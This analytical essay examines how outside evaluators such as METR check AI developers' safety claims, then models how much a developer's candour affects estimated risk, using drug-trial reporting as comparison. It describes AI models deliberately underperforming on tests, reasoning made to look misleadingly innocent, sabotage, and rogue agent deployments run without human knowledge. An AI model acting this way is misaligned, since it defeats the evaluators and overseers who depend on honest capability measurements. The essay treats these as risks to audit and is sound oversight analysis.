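A few outsiders have seen some of the evidence that companies don't publish. METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, has evaluated models in partnership with developers since 2023. Since 2025 it has also examined unpublished evidence behind their safety arguments. A reviewer with this access can find mistakes and omissions that no reader of the published report could. But METR has no legal power to demand information, so it sees only what a company agrees to show it and has to decide how far to believe what the company says about the rest.

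### What METR asks developers to confirm

Suppose METR gives a model 100 difficult programming tasks and the model fails most of them. The scores would look the same whether the model was weak or the developer had trained it to do badly at such tasks, withheld a tool that makes it much better, or already caught it failing on purpose. In the last three cases, METR would naturally but wrongly conclude that the model is weak.

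For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, METR introduced an assurance checklist, a list of factual statements that an evaluator relies on for its conclusion and asks the developer to confirm. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. METR also used an AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming deliberately. But written reasoning is good evidence only if training has not distorted it, and OpenAI knows much more about that than METR does.

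METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces a similar checklist of ten statements. For each one, METR asked whether Anthropic could confirm it and why. The main statements support different parts of a safety argument:

| What the developer confirms | What fails if it is false | What could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| No training silently weakened a dangerous ability | Low scores no longer show low ability | Training records, or staff who did the training |
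| METR knows about every tool, setting or innovation that adds much to the model's abilities | The model may be stronger inside the company than in METR's tests | A comparison of METR's scores with internal ones |
| There is no known reason for the model's reasoning to look misleadingly innocent | Innocent-looking reasoning proves little | Training records |
| Nobody has seen the model underperform on purpose at any stage of training | Low scores may be the model's choice | Monitoring records from training |
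| The company has shared everything else that researchers would consider essential | Any of the conclusions may fail | Only someone inside who knows what is missing |

The last statement is the hardest to check. Milgrom's salesman reveals everything only if the buyer can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know", and METR cannot verify that claim from the material it has received.

Even so, the checklist makes deception harder, because a company that wants to mislead METR has to put a false statement in writing instead of just leaving something out. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so a manager who lied would have to expect some colleagues to notice.

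### One review from draft to publication

A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Anthropic's pilot report, published in October 2025, concluded that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic based this conclusion on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably conceal what it was doing during them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

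The official review began on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft and the redactions it proposed. The team also received a critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing group and permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. METR then asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

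One interview is a weak check. Suppose a quarter of the relevant staff know that an answer is false, and half of those would reveal it if asked. Interviewing one randomly chosen person would then expose the falsehood 12.5% of the time, while interviewing fifteen would expose it about 87% of the time. Volunteers may also differ from colleagues who did not come forward.

The checklist included a question about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which could make that reasoning a less reliable record. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer looks like a mistake rather than a lie, since a company trying to deceive METR would be unlikely to have looked for evidence against itself. The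 exchange also suggests that a checklist may be most useful for exposing beliefs the company has not examined.

METR had less success assessing the computing power behind the models. Anthropic shared estimates of how much more "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and later explained part of its method, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.

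It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. This answer is narrower than the question, because an employee might think the risk report was misleading without believing that it broke the policy. Staff might also have made no complaints because they were afraid to, or because they preferred to go to someone outside the company.

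### Judging the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions Anthropic planned to make to the report. METR considered how much and what kind of material Anthropic was redacting, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they affected any point on which METR disagreed with the report.

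The redactions were fairly small and covered technical details of training, the filtering of training data, differences between generations of models, and the state of internal research. METR agreed that these details could help competitors or people seeking to misuse the models, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. METR thought only the compute estimates and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4 were material to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a summary of these details to the public version.

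This kind of check covers only what the company wrote into the report, so a company can avoid questions about redactions by leaving material out from the start. Anthropic's later report on the risks of automating research, from February 2026, contained no specific redactions for METR to judge. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and readers received only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate.

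### What changed during the review, and what could still fail

An earlier version of METR's review of the pilot report listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant issues, 9 minor ones, and no critical ones. METR defined a significant issue as one that introduced meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion, and a critical issue as one likely to change that conclusion.

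Some of the final issues were new, and Anthropic had answered some of the old ones in conversation, so the fall does not mean that Anthropic fixed exactly half of the problems. The totals also don't show whether Anthropic strengthened its argument or only softened its wording. Anthropic had the right to review METR's text before publication, to prevent leaks of confidential information, and made no changes. METR handled a similar situation more openly in March 2026, when it published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on the differences between the reviews (METR, 2026).

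METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4 was low, but this conclusion depended more on some of the company's answers than others. If Anthropic had misdescribed how it trained the model's reasoning, that would have weakened its claims about concealment and dangerous goals the most. METR only "mostly" agreed with those claims, but it still considered the risk low because the model's abilities were so limited.

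A false answer about those abilities would have done much more damage. If Anthropic had suppressed a skill during METR's tests, or withheld a method that made Opus 4 far more capable, the claim that the model was unreliable at complex tasks would have failed, and METR would have lost its main reason for disregarding the other doubts. METR had some protection against this because it had measured Claude models on its own software tasks. It had less protection for its conclusion about Opus 4.1, which it based partly on the unpublished information. If that information was wrong, Opus 4.1 might not have been similar enough to Opus 4 for the same argument to apply, even if the argument was right about Opus 4.

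The argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous stops working as models improve. Once a model can carry out complex tasks, the reviewer has to rely more on evidence about the model's goals and the company's safeguards, and the company holds most of that evidence.

### Four companies and a silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to stop. METR expected that, within months, it would be substantially harder to rule out a deployment that was very hard to stop.

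Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning. Each also shared unpublished information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was going. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies received a draft a week before publication but, unlike in some of METR's earlier arrangements, had no right to approve it. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models and did not wait for a product launch, so the assessment covered the internal use that release-based testing misses.

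METR acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company approved the release of its information, it could withdraw without METR telling anyone. Companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction in the report only if it thought the redaction was highly relevant to its conclusions.

Because companies could withdraw silently, readers know that four stayed but not whether a fifth read its private report and left. This option does not seem to have softened the findings much here, since the four stayed despite an unflattering main conclusion. It could matter more in a later round if one company's results were much worse than the others'.

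METR also acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with companies affected its choices. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on safety or capabilities.

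These choices all favour the companies, and a reader cannot tell how large their combined effect is. Each is still defensible, since a careful reviewer should leave out a claim it cannot defend, and the companies might not have taken part in a public ranking. A combined report also helps the worst participant and disadvantages the best. By Grossman's reasoning, a company with a good private report should want to publish it, and readers would then be suspicious of companies that did not publish theirs.

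A reader commenting on METR's summary argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That may be less true after the incidents of summer 2026. In September, companies signing the White House accord pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, so they now have more to lose by sending their evaluators away.

### Twice as fast, on evidence the public cannot see

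METR's most ambitious assessment so far, published on 5 November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Brinsa reports that this access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

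Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

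Inside access mattered to the estimate because METR could place models that Anthropic had never released on the same timeline as public ones, using the date when most employees gained access. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. The internal models make that argument much harder to maintain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of early view shortens the deployment lag and makes mutual restraint easier to sustain.

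The cause of the acceleration is less certain. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but described this estimate as subjective and substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for computing time, and the result may be useless.

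Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed the subjects it could not describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is one of the most alarming parts of the assessment, and without the details of the bottlenecks it is also one of the hardest for an outsider to check.

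Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the details could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors. A table showing which methods had produced the largest gains would be valuable to them, and publishing it could cause the race that the assessment was meant to warn about. But the argument doesn't justify withholding the evidence from every other outside expert, since a second evaluator or a government agency could examine it in confidence. Mowshowitz goes further and endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena the evidence.

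The public still learned more than it would have from a company's unreviewed statement. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and readers know that the people who saw the hidden evidence still thought the acceleration was about twofold. But readers cannot tell whether they would have interpreted that evidence the same way. METR acknowledged that much of it was ambiguous, so another competent team might have reached a different figure.

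Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also withdrew part of the assessment midway through, a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion about it. Companies often cite their spending on safety as evidence of good intentions, and this would have been a rare chance for an outsider to check that spending. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of deciding which work counts as safety. The public knows about the withdrawal because METR could report it, whereas a company could have left the spring exercise unnoticed.

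### The August report and the threshold

METR also used its access to check Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR used figures in the private version of the August report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

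A difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Whether a figure falls above or below such a threshold depends on a series of judgements. If progress is twice as fast overall and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast. If progress is 2.25 times as fast overall, which is well within METR's range, AI's contribution reaches a factor of two. A company that wanted to stay below the threshold could do so without inventing any data, by choosing a slightly lower estimate of the acceleration or attributing a little more of it to new staff.

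According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed. Cotra works at METR but describes the investigation as the work of colleagues. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows either basis.

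This statement counts in Anthropic's favour, since the company acknowledged a result it had earlier described as just out of reach. But it did so in a document for which it is legally liable to investors, and after an outside review had criticised the earlier wording, so the admission may reflect pressure on Anthropic as much as candour. By relying on expectations, Anthropic also avoided saying that its August judgement was wrong. That may be its honest view of the evidence, and METR had agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low whether or not they had crossed the threshold.

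### How independent METR is

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations. Companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering, according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. The document lists 15 evaluation reports. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the three with no company involvement were all on Chinese models. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped cooperating, METR could still test that company's public models, but it would lose the internal evidence that makes its recent work valuable.

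Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic could revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the legal standard of independence for accountants, who generally could not audit someone they had lived with or dated.

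One member of METR's team for the November assessment had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. In a field with few experts, many evaluators will have worked for a developer or may want to. METR also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

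METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it cannot criticise Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR criticised the wording of the August report and thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic still controlled which evidence METR could publish. These findings show that METR will publish unwelcome judgements about Anthropic's reasoning, but it has not yet faced the harder test of having to tell the public that a model is too dangerous to use when the company wants to keep using it.

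Anthropic has since offered better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

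For the November assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. If the new terms work as described, a future assessment should leave less hidden, though much depends on how broadly Anthropic interprets the categories. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners inside large banks. The comparison fails on the point that worries Gyges most, because Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement, while a bank cannot dismiss its examiner.

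### Motivated reasoning in safety cases

An evaluator can judge whether a company's evidence supports its conclusion, even without being able to check that the evidence is complete. This is useful because a company can mislead itself. The danger is greatest when a company writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The people who write it usually know which conclusion their employer hopes for, and they decide which evidence to gather and when to stop looking.

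Other industries have learned this from fatal accidents. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to catch the design flaws responsible. The engineers who prepared it had missed them, partly because of a widespread assumption that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases by their nature encourage such errors, since people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is.

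METR's reviews show where a similar bias could enter an AI company's argument. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of staff about how they used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions, its framing, and earlier research finding that people answer such questions inaccurately. That research was a 2025 randomised trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower, although the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. A survey carried out in good faith can therefore still measure mainly how employees feel.

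Ten of the 12 issues in the published review of the pilot report also concern places where Anthropic's argument was more reassuring than its evidence. For example, Anthropic treated the model's vulnerability to manipulation by users as a sign that the model was bad at complex tasks. The other two issues are requests for greater clarity. If honest errors were equally likely in either direction, all ten would lean towards reassurance in only about one in a thousand reviews. But METR was checking an argument that risk was low, so it had little reason to look for places where Anthropic had been too pessimistic. The pattern could therefore result from motivated reasoning or from a diligent review of an honest report.

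Some of METR's recommendations would help to tell the two apart. It asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence turned out differently. It also recommended that the company predict a model's performance in advance, because a company that has written down which results would worry it will find it harder to explain them away later. It recommended that the company put more effort into recording worrying incidents too, because a statement that staff found none means little if nobody was collecting them.

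Evaluators have biases too. A reviewer who values their access may give the company the benefit of the doubt, while one who entered the field because they feared AI may be too quick to see danger. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so on that question at least, they did not find what they had predicted.

### How much an auditor can conclude

METR's reviews differ so much in depth that a reader learns very little from the phrase "independently reviewed". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the differences clear. They range from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception by the company. Higher levels require deeper access and less trust in the company.

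At the lowest level, an auditor can conclude only that a system appears safe, assuming the company's statements about it are true. METR's review of the pilot report was roughly at this level. It covered two models over about ten weeks, and much of its evidence was written answers and figures that METR could not verify. This kind of review can find faulty reasoning and careless answers, such as the one METR caught about the training of the model's reasoning, but it is unlikely to catch a company that has prepared a consistent set of false answers.

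Assessments at higher levels depend less on that "if". The November assessment covered a whole research programme, and METR could compare the accounts of about fifteen employees with each other and with internal data. A company would find it much harder to keep a false story consistent across all of these. METR still relied on Anthropic to grant its requests and had no independent way to confirm that the data were complete.

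At the highest level, an auditor should be able to conclude that a system is safe even if the company is trying to deceive it. This would require records that the company cannot secretly alter, such as logs of what its computers were running, and a right to inspect them that the company cannot withdraw. *AI 2040* gives its inspectors something similar because the two governments in the story expect each other to cheat. No assessment that METR has published comes close to this level.

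A higher level is not always worth the extra staff and security risk. Continuous inspection needs many skilled people with access to a company's most valuable secrets, and each of them could leak those secrets or become a target for spies. The lowest level may be enough for a weak model whose limits outsiders can measure themselves. The case for a higher level grows stronger as the model becomes more capable and as the company gains more from a favourable verdict.

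## Putting developer behaviour into a risk estimate

A regulator deciding whether a company may release an AI model has to give the company's statements some weight, even if no auditor can confirm them. The regulator can do this openly by building a risk model that gives each assumption about the company its own probability. Anyone can then see how much the estimate depends on the company's honesty, and whether a different view of that honesty would change the decision.

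### From a map of causes to an event tree

Barrett and Baum's early paper *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe for Risk and Decision Analysis* (2016) uses a fault tree, which starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Here the disaster is a superintelligent AI taking control from humanity and causing a global catastrophe. This requires six conditions, including that people build an AI able to improve itself, that attempts to contain it fail, and that attempts to give it safe goals fail. The paper also marks points where people could intervene. For instance, review boards could stop dangerous projects or require containment, but might overlook secret projects. A developer's candour would matter at that point, although the model doesn't represent it separately.

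Barrett and Baum treated each event as true or false, because estimating probabilities rigorously would have taken far more research. They were also unsure about some of the logic, such as whether an AI's built-in protection would hold if any one of four safety measures worked, or only if all four did. If each measure independently had a 30% chance of failing, the protection would fail less than 1% of the time in the first case and 76% of the time in the second.

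An event tree runs forwards from a starting event, through branches, to the possible outcomes. The nuclear industry has combined fault trees and event trees since a 1975 study of reactor safety, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to adapt them to AI. One recent formula it describes multiplies the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. The formula has no factor for what the developer found or whom it told.

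The tree below adds those steps. It is purely illustrative, and its numbers describe no real company.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A new model has a dangerous capability | 0.2 |
| The developer's tests find it | 0.8 |
| The developer reports it to outsiders | *d* |
| Outside mitigation then works | 0.7 |
| A danger that nobody has mitigated causes harm | 0.1 |

Outsiders remove the danger only if the tests find it, the developer reports it and the mitigation works, which has a probability of 0.8 × *d* × 0.7, or 0.56*d*. The risk of harm is therefore

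0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.56*d*).

If the developer reports everything it finds (*d* = 1), the risk is 0.88%. It rises to 1.44% if the developer reports half of what it finds, and to 2% if it reports nothing. Some risk remains even with full reporting, because the tests miss some dangers and mitigation sometimes fails. If competition cuts the chance of finding a danger to 0.5 and the chance of reporting it to 0.3, the risk is 1.79%, only slightly lower than if the developer reported nothing.

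An analyst's choice of branches can affect the estimate as much as the probabilities assigned to them. The tree leaves out, for example, a developer that fixes a danger without reporting it. If developers fix half of the dangers they find but don't report, the risk with a completely silent developer is 1.2% instead of 2%, and full honesty lowers it by only 0.32 percentage points instead of 1.12.

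### When one cause affects several steps

The branches of a tree may depend on each other, so their probabilities can't always simply be multiplied. For example, a company in a close race may both test less and report less. Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for this problem, which are diagrams with arrows showing which events change the probability of others. Competition would have one arrow to testing and another to reporting. If an analyst knows that two failures tend to coincide but not why, a mathematical tool called a copula can describe the link without assuming a cause.

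Suppose that calm conditions and intense competition are equally likely. In calm conditions the developer finds 80% of dangers and reports all of those it finds. In intense competition it finds 50% and reports 30% of those. The average risk is then 1.34%, compared with 1.41% if the detection and reporting rates took the same values but varied independently.

The shared cause lowers the average because outsiders hear of a danger only if testing and reporting both succeed. Concealment does less damage when testing is poor, because the developer has found less to conceal. The average chance that two steps both succeed is the product of their separate averages plus their covariance, which measures how much the two chances rise and fall together. Here the product is 0.4225 and the covariance is 0.0525.

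However, the risk varies more with a shared cause, reaching 1.79% half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when the steps are independent. A government that could absorb a moderate risk but not a high one might prefer the independent case, even though its average risk is higher.

The effect on the average reverses when either of two safeguards is enough on its own. Suppose the public can learn of a danger from the company's report or, failing that, from a leak, and the company's chance of finding a danger is always 0.8. In calm conditions the company reports everything it finds, and staff would leak 40% of anything it concealed. In intense competition it reports 30%, and staff, afraid for their jobs, leak only 10% of the rest. A danger that the company has found then stays hidden 31.5% of the time on average, compared with 26.25% if reports and leaks varied independently. The risk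 is 1.23% instead of 1.17%, because the competition that reduces reporting also makes leaks less likely when they are most needed.

Competition might instead worry staff more and make them more willing to leak. If the two leak rates are swapped, the average risk falls to 1.12%. An analyst therefore needs to know why people leak as well as how often they do.

Competition could also make dangerous capabilities more likely. If their probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 under intense competition, and testing and reporting change as before, the average risk is 1.78% with the shared cause and 1.76% without it. Dangerous capabilities then tend to appear when safeguards are weakest, which raises the risk slightly more than the overlap between poor testing and concealment lowers it.

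### Asking experts

Analysts usually turn to expert judgement when they have no data. In a 2025 study that Touzet and colleagues describe, cybersecurity experts saw increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve, and estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of an attack. An analyst could ask about reporting in the same concrete way, for example by describing a dangerous test result, a rival two months behind and a release worth $200 million, then asking how likely the developer would be to tell a regulator within 30 days. Experts can disagree usefully about a question this specific, whereas asking them how honest AI companies are would mostly measure their general opinion of the industry.

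Even good questions don't remove experts' bias. People tend to judge an event more likely if examples come easily to mind. After the publicity about agents' posts on a German wiki, an expert will probably remember a concealed incident more readily than a confidential report that a company made on time.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, a standard way of reducing such problems. Experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks from AI. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6%, or about 7% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

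These answers suggest that experts take competition very seriously, but the 16.6% figure can't serve as the probability of a single branch of the tree. It covers the whole path from racing to disaster, including whatever each expert assumed about companies' honesty, so combining it with a separate reporting rate would count the same behaviour twice. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different precautions.

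Saeri and colleagues also warn against combining the risks. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With exactly a 10% chance each, those 18 risks would have an 85% chance of causing at least one catastrophe if they were independent, but only a 10% chance if the catastrophes always happened together. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts which case is closer to the truth, but think the outcomes are probably correlated.

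### Learning from a developer's record

An analyst can also start with a few developer types and revise the probability of each as evidence arrives. Suppose candid developers report 95% of the dangers they find, evasive ones report 20%, and the two types are equally common. The expected reporting rate is then 57.5%, which gives a risk of 1.36%.

An auditor then discovers one dangerous result in a developer's old test records and checks what the developer did about it:

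| What the auditor learns | Chance that the developer is candid | Expected reporting rate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 57.5% | 1.36% |
| The developer reported the result | 83% | 82% | 1.08% |
| The developer withheld it | 6% | 24% | 1.73% |

In this example, one withheld result harms a developer's reputation more than one report helps it, because candid developers almost never withhold anything.

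A developer could exploit this method by reporting minor dangers that it can disclose without harming itself. If evasive developers report 90% of minor dangers and candid ones report 95%, ten such reports in a row raise the chance that a developer is candid only from 50% to 63%. A single report that harms the developer's own interests raises it much more. Old evidence also becomes less reliable when a developer's circumstances change, such as when it loses a comfortable lead.

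### Assuming the worst

A regulator can also skip estimating honesty and assume that the developer will report nothing, which gives a risk of 2%. Other industries do something similar for their worst accidents. Nuclear regulators, for example, require a plant to withstand a major pipe break combined with the worst single failure of a safety system, however unlikely that combination is. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined combine fixed requirements like this with probability estimates. They want AI regulation to do the same and to demand firm guarantees against the gravest harms, but they concede that no one can yet give such guarantees for today's AI models.

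Assuming the worst prevents a company from lowering its estimated risk with promises, but it also gives the company less reason to report, because reporting would not lower the estimate either. A possible compromise comes from the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or testing, and does not count estimated probabilities. An AI regulator could likewise assume that a developer will stay silent unless the regulator can check for itself, for instance because the developer's test records go automatically to an outside evaluator.

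A developer could do more harm by falsely announcing that its model was safe than by staying silent, because hospitals might then postpone work on their networks. If the chance that an unmitigated danger causes harm rose from 0.1 to 0.15 as a result, the risk would be 3%.

### Evidence from drug trials

The behaviour of companies in other industries is a less arbitrary starting point, but only where someone knows both what the companies found and what they published. Antidepressant trials meet this condition because a company seeking US approval for a drug must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials, including the disappointing ones.

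*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with the versions in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and journals published all but one of them. Most of the other 36 were either unpublished or published in a way that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look 32% more effective than the full set did.

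In a follow-up with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs:

| Trials the FDA did not consider positive | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 36 | 15 |
| Not published | 22 (61%) | 6 (40%) |
| Published as if positive | 11 (31%) | 2 (13%) |
| Published accurately | 3 (8%) | 7 (47%) |

Turner and colleagues count the older trials slightly differently, which gives 11% instead of 8%. In the tree, the risk would be 1.91% with a reporting rate of 8% and 1.48% with a rate of 47%.

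In the years between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began to require companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law required them to report results. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major part in the improvement, though lawsuits and bad publicity may also have helped. Enforcement of the law has been weak, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected.

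The table also justifies counting disguised results separately from missing ones. Even an accurate report can mislead a hurried reader. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers 105 trials, including the original 74. It found that journals reported 15 negative trials as negative, but the summaries of five of them still concluded that the treatment worked. An analyst who counts every published finding as a report will set *d* too high.

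These figures apply only partly to AI. The FDA saw every result, so the figures measure what companies told doctors and the public. They are relevant to public warnings about AI models but are little help in estimating how often a developer would withhold a finding from a government that had a right to it. They also don't show who was responsible for the gaps, since journals may have rejected some papers that companies submitted, whereas an AI developer can publish on its own website. And an unsuccessful trial usually means that a drug doesn't help, while a dangerous capability could kill strangers. That danger might make staff less willing to hide the capability, or give the company more to lose by revealing it.

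The newer sample is also small. Seven accurate reports out of 15 are compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 73%, and the real uncertainty is wider because one company's decisions are not independent of each other. Five of the six unpublished newer trials tested one drug, vilazodone. Among the older drugs, *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* found that the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion. An industry average is therefore a poor guide to any one company, though it may help an analyst estimate how common evasive developers are before seeing their records.

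The improvement after trial registration may apply to AI better than the percentages do. It supports having a public list of the tests AI developers run, although drug companies, unlike AI developers, need trials to win approval and so can't avoid scrutiny by testing less.

### The withholding rate that changes a decision

Before arguing about the right reporting rate, an analyst can work out whether it would affect the decision. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out a six-step method and applies it to AI-assisted cyberattacks, points out that numerical estimates make it possible to compare a risk with a limit set by a regulator or a developer. In the illustrative tree, a withholding rate of *w* gives a risk, in per cent, of

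0.88 + 1.12*w*.

A regulator that accepts a risk of up to 1.2% should approve the release if *w* is below (1.2 − 0.88)/1.12, or about 29%, and refuse it otherwise. The threshold depends on the limit and on how good the developer's tests are:

| Highest acceptable risk | Highest acceptable withholding rate if tests find 80% of dangers | Highest acceptable withholding rate if tests find 50% of dangers |
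|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 11% | None |
| 1.2% | 29% | None |
| 1.5% | 55% | 29% |
| 2.0% | Any | Any |

"None" means that the regulator should refuse even a perfectly honest developer. At a limit of 1.2%, a company that finds only half of its dangers has to improve its tests to qualify, because being more open would not be enough.

If we use the antidepressant studies as a rough guide and count both missing and disguised results as withheld, the withholding rate is between 53% and 92%. At a limit of 1.2%, the regulator would refuse at any rate in that range, so it doesn't need a better estimate. At a limit of 1.5%, the threshold lies just inside the range, so better evidence about the company could change the decision.

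### When a check is worth its cost

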